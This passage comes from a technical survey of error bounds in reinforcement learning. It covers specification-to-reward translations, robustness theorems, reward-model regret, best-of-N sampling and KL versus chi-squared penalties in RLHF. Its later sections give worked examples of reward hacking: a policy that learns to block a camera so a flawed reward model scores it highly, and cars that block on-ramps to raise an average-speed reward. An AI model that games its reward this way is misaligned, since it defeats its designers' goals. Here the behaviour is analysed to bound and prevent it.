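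The order of converting and adding also matters. Suppose five links each raise a coin's probability of heads by 0.01, from 0.50 to 0.55 in total. Each link has a relative entropy of about 0.0002. Converting each to a distance and then adding gives the correct total, 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Adding first gives 0.001, which converts to 0.022, less than half the true distance. Adding first is invalid because relative entropy does not obey the triangle inequality, as Gibbs and Su (2002) point out in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. The actual relative entropy between the first coin and the last is about 0.005, five times the sum.

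For independent events within one run, however, converting last is valid and gives a better bound. Relative entropies of independent parts add exactly. For 100 flips of the fair coin and 100 flips of the 51% coin, the total relative entropy is 0.02, which converts to a total variation distance of at most 0.1. The coupling argument for 100 time steps would give 0.63. The true distance is about 0.08. The bound from relative entropy grows with the square root of the number of flips, more slowly than a sum of the errors per flip.

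Pinsker's inequality is uninformative when the relative entropy $D$ exceeds 2, because its bound on the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is then above 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $d_{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, gives a bound below 1 for every finite $D$. It is the tighter of the two when $D$ exceeds about 1.594, according to *On f-Divergences*.

A bound on total variation distance does not, in general, give a bound on relative entropy. If p gives probability 0.01 to an event that is impossible under q, the relative entropy of p from q is infinite, although the total variation distance may be only 0.01. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls* (2012) mentions that, under some conditions, relative entropy is at most twice the total variation distance times ln(1/m), where m is the smallest probability that q gives to any outcome. If m is one in a million, a distance of 0.01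 becomes a relative entropy of up to 0.28. Converting this back with Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of up to 0.37, so the two conversions have made the bound 37 times larger without any new error.

The Kantorovich distance takes into account how far apart states are. Gibbs and Su prove that, for finitely many states,

$$d_{\min}\cdot d_{TV} \;\le\; K_d \;\le\; d_{\max}\cdot d_{TV},$$

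where $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest distances between two different states. Suppose a warehouse aisle has 101 possible positions, one metre apart. A localisation link has a Kantorovich error of 0.05 metres, and a planning link, whose gain is 1 in either distance, adds a total variation error of 0.01. The table shows the two ways of combining them.

| Final distance | Localisation error | Planning error | Total |
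|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Kantorovich | 0.05 m | 100 × 0.01 = 1 m | 1.05 m |

Converting from total variation to Kantorovich distance and back would multiply an error by 100, one less than the number of positions. A finer grid also makes the conversion from Kantorovich distance to total variation looser. If the positions were one centimetre apart, the localisation error of 0.05 metres would give a bound of 5 on total variation, which guarantees nothing because total variation cannot exceed 1.

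If positions can be any real number, a bound on one error may not give a bound on the other. A robot that always stops one millimetre from its target has a Kantorovich error of one millimetre and a total variation error of 1, and moving it closer reduces only the Kantorovich error. The opposite can happen when distances are unbounded. If a robot ends up n metres from its target with probability 1/n and otherwise reaches it, the total variation error falls towards 0 as n grows, but the Kantorovich error is always one metre.

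### Choosing the best option

A link that selects the best option can turn an arbitrarily small error into a completely different decision. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example in which an agent at position x receives a reward of cx. The agent should go right if c is slightly above 0 and left if c is slightly below 0.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take route A, with a true score of 10, or route B, with a true score of 9.999. If the reward model scores A 0.001 too low and B 0.001 too high, the robot takes B. Suppose also that the score doesn't include collisions, and that the robot never hits anyone on A but hits someone 5% of the time at a workbench on B. Then an error of 0.001 raises the collision probability from 0 to 0.05. If the true scores were a billionth apart, an error of a billionth would have the same effect, so no finite gain can cover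 every such case.

The loss in score is still small. If every score is within η of its true value, the chosen option's true score is at most 2η below the best, because the error can make the best option look η worse and the chosen one η better. This link can therefore preserve a bound on the score, but not a bound on behaviour or on anything the score leaves out.

Xu proves that the same jump occurs in Markov decision processes whenever several actions are tied for best in some state. To show this, Xu raises the value of one tied action by ε and finds the rewards that would produce the new values. These differ from the original rewards by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet they make that action the only best one. Even if the policy splits its choice evenly among m tied actions, its action probabilities in that state still move by a total variation distance of 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and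 0.9 for ten.

Xu argues that this helps explain abrupt changes in language models trained by reinforcement learning, because many different answers can earn nearly the same reward. The theorem applies to exactly optimal policies, which practical training rarely finds, so it shows that such jumps are possible but not how often they happen.

A large enough margin between actions prevents the jump. If the best action's value exceeds every other by at least g, value errors below g/2 cannot change the choice. With g = 1 and γ = 0.99, a reward error below 0.005 leaves the choice unchanged, because it changes the values by less than 0.5.

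Another remedy is to choose at random, with better actions more likely. Engineers can do this by adding a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, to the reward. The best policy then chooses action a with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, where Q(a) is the action's value with the bonus included and the temperature α sets the amount of randomness. Xu proves that a reward error of ε then changes the action probabilities in any state by a total variation distance of at most

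$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

For a single choice between the two routes, γ is 0. With α = 0.1, the reward model's error of 0.001 changes the probability of taking route A by at most 0.005. But the robot often takes the worse option. If A's score were 0.1 higher than B's, the robot would still take B 27% of the time. A lower temperature makes that mistake rarer but increases the gain. With γ = 0.99, the gain is 500 for α = 0.1 and 5,000 for α = 0.01.

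Thresholds cause the same problem. If a robot stops when it estimates at least a 0.5 probability that a person is ahead, it stops at an estimate of 0.501 but not at 0.499. A threshold in the chain is safe only if the accumulated error is smaller than the distance between the estimate and the threshold. Designers can't always ensure that margin, and for some temporal specifications no robust reduction to a reward function exists.

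## Translating a temporal specification into a reward function

A formal specification for the warehouse robot might read "eventually reach the depot" or "never collide". To train a policy, engineers usually need rewards for individual actions, so someone has to translate the sentence into numbers. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this link preserves the best policy and when it also preserves nearly best ones. (Reinforcement learning is the training of a policy by trial and error.)

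"Eventually reach Y" and "always avoid X" are temporal specifications, which are statements about a whole run of unlimited length. The first is a reachability specification, and the second is a safety specification. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines operators like "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" into longer statements, such as "visit the charger infinitely often". A policy's value under a temporal specification is the probability that its run satisfies the specification.

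### What a faithful translation requires

Two common ways to turn the rewards of an endless run into one number are the discounted sum, with discount factor γ, and the limit average. The limit average is the value that the average reward per time step approaches as the number of steps grows.

A specification can depend on what happened earlier in the run, so Alur and colleagues let the reward depend on it too. They use a reward machine, which has a finite set of internal states and updates its state after every transition. The reward depends on both the internal state and what the robot just did. For example, a machine with the states "not yet arrived" and "arrived" can give different rewards before and after the robot first reaches the depot.

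An optimality-preserving translation takes the specification and the environment's states, actions, starting state, and labels, which mark the states that count as "depot" or "collision", and returns a new objective. It can't use the transition probabilities, because in reinforcement learning nobody knows them in advance. Whatever they are, every policy that is optimal for the new objective must also be optimal for the specification.

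### Discounted rewards can prefer the wrong route

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward meets this requirement for reachability. Their counterexample has four states, which could be a start, a depot, a queue and a dead end. From the start, the robot can take a shortcut that leads to the depot with probability $p$ and otherwise to the dead end. It can also join the queue, from which it moves to the depot with probability $q$ at each time step. If $q$ is above 0, a robot in the queue eventually reaches the depot with probability 1, though it may take a long time.

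Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival and γ is 0.99. If the shortcut works 90% of the time, its discounted value is 0.9. If $q$ is 0.001, the robot waits 1,000 time steps in the queue on average, and the queue's value is only about 0.09. The trained robot would therefore take the shortcut, even though the queue never fails. With γ = 0.9999, the queue's value rises to 0.909 and the robot correctly chooses it. But if the queue moves ten times more slowly, its value falls to 0.50 and the robot takes the shortcut again.

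A more carefully designed reward cannot avoid the problem. If the shortcut always works and the queue never moves, the translation has to give the shortcut a higher total reward, by some margin. Because of discounting, there is a time step after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than half this margin. Now suppose the queue does move, but so slowly that the robot is almost certainly still waiting at that time step, and the shortcut fails very occasionally. The totals barely change, so the shortcut still has the higher one, even though only the queue is now certain to get the robot to the depot.

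This argument covers every reward machine, every discount factor below 1, and even rewards that depend on the entire history. A similar argument works for safety. The argument requires the engineer to fix the rewards and the discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues describe earlier translations from LTL that preserve optimality if a parameter, such as the discount factor, is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

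### Average rewards work for reachability and safety

Reachability and safety specifications can both be translated into reward machines if rewards are evaluated by their limit average. For reachability, the machine gives a reward of 0 at each time step until the robot arrives and 1 afterwards. A run's limit average is then 1 if the robot arrives, no matter how late, and 0 otherwise. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 at each time step until the first collision and 0 from then on.

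The expected average reward then equals the probability of satisfying the specification, for every policy and environment. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best probability, so this link has a gain of 1.

The method does not extend directly to "visit the charger infinitely often". A reward machine that observes only whether the robot is at the charger, and has to work in every environment, must give a higher average reward for always being there than for never being there. A robot that returns once every million time steps satisfies the specification, but its average reward can be almost as low as if it never returned. The rewards can then favour, over this behaviour, a policy that keeps the robot at the charger forever with probability 0.99 and breaks the robot otherwise. Alur and colleagues prove that every machine of this type fails in some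 environment. They leave open whether a machine designed for one particular set of states and actions could succeed.

### A tiny error in the model can reverse the choice

Engineers often train a policy in an estimated model of the environment. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if small errors in this model make the trained policy only slightly worse. Formally, for every environment and every ε > 0, there must be some η > 0 such that if each estimated transition probability is within η of the true one, then every policy that is optimal in the estimate is within ε of optimal in the true environment.

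Safety specifications are not robust. Alur and colleagues show this with a small environment adapted from work by Michael Littman and others, and a similar example shows the same effect. A robot can wait in a bay or drive down an aisle. In the true warehouse, waiting is safe and driving down the aisle always leads to a collision. The estimated model contains two small errors. It assigns a waiting robot a collision probability of 10⁻⁹ at every time step, and it assigns the aisle a probability of 10⁻⁹ of leading to a locked room where no collision can happen.

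| Score | Wait, true model | Aisle, true model | Wait, estimate | Aisle, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of never colliding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability of no collision in 1,000 time steps | 1 | 0 | 0.999999 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 minus the discounted collision penalty, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999999 | 10⁻⁹ |

In the first row, the estimate makes the aisle the better choice. A robot that waits forever with any fixed positive collision probability per time step is certain to collide eventually, so even a negligible chance of reaching the locked room is better than waiting. Errors a thousand times smaller would lead to the same choice. In the true warehouse, taking the aisle has value 0, while the best policy has value 1. In the other two rows, the distant future has little or no weight, so waiting remains the better choice.

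Discounted rewards are always robust, by the simulation lemma, but limit-average rewards are not always robust, because they can express "never collide" exactly and so have the same discontinuity as that specification.

### Why a bound on reward cannot be passed back

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so a translation that only preserves optimal policies is not enough. Such a translation, or reduction, is robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is some ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of the best reward is within ε of the best value under the specification. Robustness is the condition for turning a bound on the training error into a bound on the error under the specification.

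Alur and colleagues allow a reduction to change the environment as well as the objective, for instance by adding memory or a new final state, as long as the changed environment can be simulated without knowing the original transition probabilities. They call the reduction step-wise if each time step in the changed environment uses at most one time step in the original. They prove that no robust step-wise reduction translates safety specifications into a robust objective for which an optimal policy exists. Discounted reward is such an objective.

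The example of the bay and the aisle shows why. Suppose such a reduction existed. The true warehouse and the estimate have the same states, actions and labels, so the engineer would get the same rewards for both. Take the policy that earns the most reward in the estimate.

- Discounted rewards are robust, so if the estimate is close enough, this policy also earns nearly the most reward in the true warehouse. By the assumed reduction, it is then nearly the best at never colliding there, so it must almost always wait.
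- A robust reduction also preserves exact optimality. The same policy must therefore be the best at never colliding in the estimate, which means that it must take the aisle.

No policy can do both. The proof also covers reductions that use any fixed number of original time steps at once. It leaves open whether an unlimited number would help, and simulating such a reduction could take a very long time.

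For the chain from values to a policy, this is worse than a large gain, because even with a gain of 1,000, engineers could meet a target by making the later errors small enough. For any such translation into discounted rewards, there are environments where no positive training error is small enough to guarantee the target. Proving that the robot's policy is within 0.000001 of the best discounted reward therefore does not bound how far its probability of never colliding is from the best possible, unless further facts about the warehouse are known.

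Limit-average rewards translate the training error back to the specification with a gain of 1, so they do not amplify it. But they move the problem to a later step, where a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can lead to an arbitrarily poor choice of policy.

### Learning the specification directly

Alur and colleagues separately prove that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for learning safety specifications directly from experience, without rewards, although such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. A learning algorithm is PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of the policies it outputs are more than ε worse than the best. N may depend on ε, δ, the number of states and actions, and the size of the specification, but not on the transition probabilities.

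Suppose a robot starts in the left bay and can either stay there or move permanently to the right bay. In one warehouse, the left bay is perfectly safe and the right bay has a small collision probability η per time step. In another, the bays are swapped. If ε is below ½, no policy can be within ε of the best in both warehouses, since a robot that stays in the unsafe bay is certain to collide eventually.

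Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to output at most N = 1,000,000 bad policies with probability 0.9. With η = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the robot has no collision during the first 2,000,001 policies with probability about 0.905. By the union bound, in either warehouse, the guarantee holds and no collision occurs with probability at least 0.8. But without a collision, the algorithm gets the same data in both warehouses. On that data, it would have to output at most a million policies that are bad for the first warehouse with probability at least 0.8, and likewise for the second. These two outcomes cannot both occur, because each of the 2,000,001 policies is bad for at least one warehouse, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

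This theorem covers every learning algorithm, whether or not it uses rewards. It doesn't imply the theorem about reductions, because a robust reduction may use a different ε′ for each set of transition probabilities, while N has to be the same for all of them. With small changes, the proof also works for reachability, and the result extends to limit-average rewards because they can express safety.

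### Average rewards for all ω-regular objectives

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) settled the open question about average rewards. They consider ω-regular objectives, which finite automata can recognise on infinite runs and which include everything LTL can express.

They first show that the rewards need memory. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays away gets the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits. This holds even if every transition is certain and the engineer knows the whole environment.

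Their reward machine tracks an automaton for the specification and searches for sets of situations in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying it. Once the agent is in such a set, the machine gives a reward of 1 per time step for following a prescribed action in each situation, and stops if the agent deviates. Which sets qualify depends on which transitions are possible, so the machine also records every transition observed so far, which can make it exponentially large. If the engineer already knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

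Two facts make the translation work. No policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the specification. And for every policy, there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's probability. The best average reward $V^*_{\text{avg}}$ therefore equals the best probability $V^*_{\text{spec}}$. If a policy π is within ε of the best average reward, then

$$V_{\text{spec}}(\pi) \ge V_{\text{avg}}(\pi) \ge V^*_{\text{avg}} - \varepsilon = V^*_{\text{spec}} - \varepsilon.$$

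The translation thus preserves optimality and is a robust reduction with a gain of 1. This doesn't contradict the non-existence theorem, because limit-average reward is not a robust objective. Errors in the transition probabilities can still change which policy is chosen.

Le and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can learn LTL objectives in the limit without prior knowledge of the environment. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm learns is optimal. But nobody can tell when that round has been reached, so the result gives no error bound for a policy about to be deployed.

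In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) converge in the limit without using rewards. At each stage, their algorithm halves the tolerance, the failure probability and a guess at the smallest non-zero transition probability. They describe the 2024 result as convergence in value only, although its theorem also gives exactly optimal policies from some round on. Their actual contribution is to relate the number of stages required to properties of the environment, especially the gap between the best policy and the next best. They prove a lower bound on this gap. For four states, two actions and transition probabilities in multiples of 0.001, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

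In practice, good policies appeared much sooner. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies stabilised at stage 2 in the median case. But on one benchmark, the upper and lower bounds on the policy's value began to converge only around stage 16. An engineer who needs a proven number for the chain has to wait for those bounds to converge.

*Regret-free* learning provides a weaker guarantee. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024), the total shortfall over all training episodes grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches 0. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that such an algorithm may still output poor policies infinitely often, as long as they become rare.

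Another line of work restricts the specification. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, translate absolute liveness specifications, which no finite part of a run can violate, into average rewards. Their method preserves optimality and converges without resetting the environment, if the agent can get from every state to every other. It suits tasks such as "visit the charger infinitely often", but not "never collide", which a single collision violates. The closest absolute liveness specification is "eventually stop colliding", which permits any finite number of collisions.

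### Deadlines restore both properties

The difficulties so far come from infinite runs. At about the same time as Alur and colleagues, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that a PAC-MDP algorithm exists for an LTL specification exactly when the specification is finitary. A specification is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H time steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the depot within 1,000 time steps" is finitary, while "eventually reach the depot" is not.

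With a deadline, discounted rewards can also rank policies by their probability of success. Suppose a reward machine counts time steps and gives a reward of 1 at the deadline, time step H, if the robot has met the requirement, and 0 otherwise. The discounted value of every policy is then $\gamma^H$ times its probability of success. A policy whose value is within ε′ of the best therefore has a probability of success within $\varepsilon'/\gamma^H$ of the best. With γ = 0.99, the error grows by a factor of about 2.7 for 100 time steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. An engineer can remove this factor by making the reward $\gamma^{-H}$ instead of 1, or by not discounting.

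Finitary specifications are also robust, because the earlier bound for runs with a fixed horizon applies to them. If the estimated transition distributions are within total variation distance 10⁻⁶ of the true ones, the policy chosen using the estimate loses at most about 0.002 in the probability of satisfying the specification over 1,000 time steps. The deadline therefore restores both optimality and robustness, but the specification covers only the steps up to the deadline, so a robot that is safe for 1,000 time steps may collide at the next one.

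A policy's expected discounted penalty already bounds the probability of a collision within a given number of time steps. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1 and the policy's expected discounted penalty is C. A collision within the first k time steps contributes at least $\gamma^k$ to the discounted penalty, so its probability is at most $C/\gamma^k$. For C = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.00027 for 100 time steps. For 1,000 time steps, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

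Discounted temporal logics include discounting in the specification itself. In a simple version of "never collide", the obligation ends with probability 1 − γ after each time step. The probability of colliding while the obligation is still in force is exactly the expected discounted penalty. For this operator, and for a matching version of "eventually", the translation to discounted rewards preserves optimality, passes errors back with a gain of 1, and is robust. But the discounting changes the requirement. With γ = 0.99, the robot has to avoid collisions for only 100 time steps on average, and a policy that is certain to collide much later can score almost perfectly.

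### Facts about the environment

The non-existence theorems assume that the engineer knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Even a single fact can help. Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival at the depot, and the policy most likely to arrive takes m time steps on average in the runs that do. Since $1-\gamma^T \le (1-\gamma)T$ for an arrival at time T, discounting lowers that policy's value by at most (1 − γ)m. A policy within ε′ of the best discounted reward is therefore within

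$$\varepsilon' + (1-\gamma)\,m$$

of the best probability of arriving. For m = 1,000 and γ = 0.99999, the link adds a tolerance of 0.01. The translation still does not preserve exact optimality, because a slightly less reliable route may win by being faster, but a bound on the training error now gives a useful bound on the specification. Palasamudram and colleagues list expected distance among the quantities that make PAC guarantees possible, along with mixing time and the smallest non-zero transition probability.

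Knowing the smallest probability, $p_{\min}$, helps an algorithm distinguish a rare event from an impossible one. If a collision in the bay is possible, the probability that n attempts all avoid it is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. With $p_{\min}$ = 0.01, 688 attempts without a collision are enough to rule it out with a failure probability of 0.001. With $p_{\min}$ at one in a million, the robot needs about 6.9 million attempts. Some PAC algorithms use $p_{\min}$, and Alur and colleagues mention another that requires only the set of possible transitions.

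Either fact also restores some robustness. If an estimate includes exactly the transitions that are possible, small errors in their probabilities change the value of a fixed memoryless policy only slightly, because that value solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients also change only slightly. How small the errors must be still depends on the environment. In the earlier corridor example, rarer exits would amplify the errors more. Knowing $p_{\min}$ does not make a fixed discount factor preserve exact optimality, because two routes can differ by a millionth in their probability of success, and the usual arrival reward will favour the faster one even if it is less likely to succeed.

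### Including the uncertainty in the specification

An engineer who knows only a range for each transition probability can look for the policy with the best worst case over that range. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) motivates this approach by noting that people usually estimate the probabilities from samples and never know them exactly. In a robust Markov decision process, each action has a set of possible distributions over next states. After the agent acts, an adversary chooses one of them, much as demonic choice picks the worst option in pGCL.

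In *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compute the exact worst-case probability of satisfying any ω-regular objective if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets. They prove that the agent and the adversary each have an optimal policy that needs no memory or randomness. Their algorithm finds the worst case for a fixed policy of this kind in polynomial time, then improves the policy step by step until no better one exists. The resulting guarantee holds for every model in the set, just as McIver and Morgan's nearly fair coin includes its tolerance. However, the method does not translate the specification into rewards, so it restores neither an optimality-preserving translation nor a robust reduction.

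The guarantee, the worst-case probability of never colliding, can still be 0. This happens in the bay if the set allows a collision probability of 10⁻⁹ per time step, because the adversary can choose that value at every step. The guarantee for the aisle is also 0, because the set includes the true model, in which the aisle leads to a certain collision. If a locked gate makes a collision in the bay physically impossible, the engineer can exclude the collision transition from the set, and the guarantee for waiting rises from 0 to 1.

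## From the reward function to a learned reward model and a policy

A reward function may represent the specification well, but engineers train the policy on a learned reward model, which only estimates that function. Regret is how much less reward the trained policy gets under the original reward function than the best policy would. The bound on regret depends mostly on whether the learned model is accurate everywhere or only on average over the data.

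### A model that is accurate everywhere

Suppose the reward model $\hat r$ differs from the reward function $r$ by at most ε for every state and action. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ under $r$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its total under $\hat r$. The rewards at time step t differ by at most ε and are discounted by $\gamma^t$, so the two totals differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) for every policy.

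Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best under $\hat r$. The regret splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most 0, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest total under $\hat r$. Each of the others is at most ε/(1 − γ), so

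$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the same approach with more general measures of reward error. It first bounds the difference in value for each policy and then derives a bound on regret. If training falls η short of the maximum $\hat J$, the regret bound rises by η.

Engineers may build several reward models in sequence, for example a large model fitted to human choices, a smaller copy of it, and a compressed version of the copy. Suppose the first is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the original reward function everywhere, and each later model is within $\varepsilon_i$ of the one before it. The last is then within $\sum\varepsilon_i$ of the original reward function, and the regret is at most $2\sum\varepsilon_i/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ applies only once because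 the engineers choose a policy only at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and three approximations of 0.002 each, the bound is 1.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum total discounted reward is 100.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a uniform bound on the error is unrealistic. In one example, a designer wants short commutes and rewards a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all traffic. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars block the on-ramps, so the highway moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. For those drivers, the gap between the reward and the designer's goal has no limit.

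### A model that is accurate on average

Testing a reward model on data measures its average error on that data. If x is a state-action pair, μ(x) is the fraction of the data in which x occurs, and Δ(x) is the size of the model's error at x, then the average error is $\bar\varepsilon = \sum_x \mu(x)\Delta(x)$.

A trained policy meets situations with different frequencies, $d_\pi(x)$. These are its occupancy measure, which counts each time step with its discount weight and scales the total to 1. The average error under the policy follows from a change of measure:

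$$\sum_x d_\pi(x)\,\Delta(x) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{d_\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}\,\Delta(x) \;\le\; C_\pi\,\bar\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \max_x \frac{d_\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}.$$

The factor $C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient. If the policy meets one situation fifty times as often as the data contained it, $C_\pi$ is at least 50. If the policy reaches a situation that the data never contained, $C_\pi$ is infinite. Using this bound in the two outer brackets above gives

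$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Engineers can try to keep $C_{\pi^*}$ small by collecting data on good behaviour. Controlling $C_{\hat\pi}$ is harder, because training steers the policy towards situations with high scores, including those where the score is too high.

Suppose the warehouse robot makes a single choice, so γ is 0. In 99.9% of the data, the true reward is 0.9 and the model predicts it exactly. In the other 0.1%, a parcel blocks the camera whose images the model scores. The true reward there is 0, but the model gives 1. The average error is 0.001, but the policy with the highest score blocks the camera every time. It receives a true reward of 0 while the best policy receives 0.9, so the regret is 0.9. The coverage coefficient is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the change of measure bounds the error under this policy by 1,000 ×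 0.001 = 1, which equals the actual error. If the fault affected one data point in a million, the average error would fall to 0.000001 and the regret would still be 0.9.

Less thorough optimisation does less damage. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N options from a reference policy, here the one that produced the data, and takes the option with the highest score. No option can become more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the coverage coefficient is at most N. The table gives the results for the robot.

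| N | Probability of blocking the camera | Average score from the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.963 | 0.331 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

In practice a larger N also finds options that really are better, so the true reward usually rises before it falls. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. They measure the model by its mean squared error ε² under the reference policy and replace the largest ratio with an average one,

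$$A_\pi = \sum_x d_\pi(x)\,\frac{d_\pi(x)}{\mu(x)},$$

which is never larger than $C_\pi$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under π is at most $\sqrt{A_\pi\,\varepsilon^2}$. Their regret bound for best-of-N has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as good options become easier to find, and another that grows like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. The best N gives a bound proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and they prove that best-of-N can't improve on this rate in general. To make the bound ten times smaller, an engineer therefore has to make ε about 32 times smaller.

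Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For any method that uses only the reference policy and the reward model, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the method's regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{A\,\varepsilon^2}$. Here A, which must be at least 16, is an upper bound on the average coverage ratio of the policy used for comparison. With A = 100 and ε = 0.02, the regret is at least 0.05. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly reports that, when learning from a fixed dataset, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data if the best policy's coverage coefficient is infinite.

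The kind of average also matters. People usually compare two options instead of scoring one, so engineers often measure how frequently the model ranks a pair wrongly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a small ranking error does not imply a small squared error, or the reverse. For example, suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, and the model scores them 0, 0.1 and 1. The model ranks every pair correctly, but if the robot must choose between a certain 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1, the model scores the safe choice 0.1 and the gamble 0.5. The robot therefore gambles and gets, on average, 0.4 less true reward than the safe choice would give.

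### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on human judgments, adds a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training maximizes

$$\hat J(\pi) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a single choice, the resulting policy has D of at most 1/β. The reference policy has a penalty of 0, so the new policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in score, which is at most 1.

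With Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.005 limits the change in average reward to 0.05. That protects against a large loss but equally rules out a large gain. If the model's errors have a normal distribution under the reference policy, a larger divergence can still give a useful bound. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an argument that applies here. Let X be a quantity with a normal distribution under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality for KL divergence says that, for every t > 0, a policy with divergence D can raise the average of X by at most

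$$\frac{D}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Choosing the best t gives $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. If X is the model's error, with σ = 0.1 and an average of 0 under the reference policy, a divergence of 2 limits the average error to 0.2.

KL divergence is much less sensitive than the coverage coefficient to how rare a situation is. The policy that always blocks the camera has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the fault were a thousand times rarer, the divergence would only double, to about 13.8, while the coverage coefficient would rise from a thousand to a million.

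Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore propose a penalty based on χ² divergence, which is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,(A_\pi - 1)$$

when the data come from the reference policy. This penalizes the same average coverage ratio that multiplies the squared error in the change of measure. The table compares the two penalties for the robot, whose reference policy blocks the camera 0.1% of the time.

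| β | Probability of blocking the camera, KL penalty | Probability of blocking the camera, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 0.02 | 12.9% | 0.60% |
| 0.01 | 95.7% | 1.1% |

The two penalties are not equally strict at the same β, but as β falls, the probability of blocking the camera rises much faster under the KL penalty. The KL penalty multiplies the odds of blocking the camera by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, while the χ² penalty multiplies the probability by about 1 + 0.1/β. The χ² penalty is just as strong against a rare option that really is better, so the policy may miss it.

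Their method, χPO, adds the new penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The number of comparisons χPO needs grows with the average coverage ratio of whichever policy it has to match. The number DPO needs grows with the worst coverage among all the policies it could produce. Both numbers also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards because, under the usual model of human comparisons, people almost always choose the better of two very unequal options, and their choices then give little information about the size of the difference.

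### Penalizing situations as well as actions

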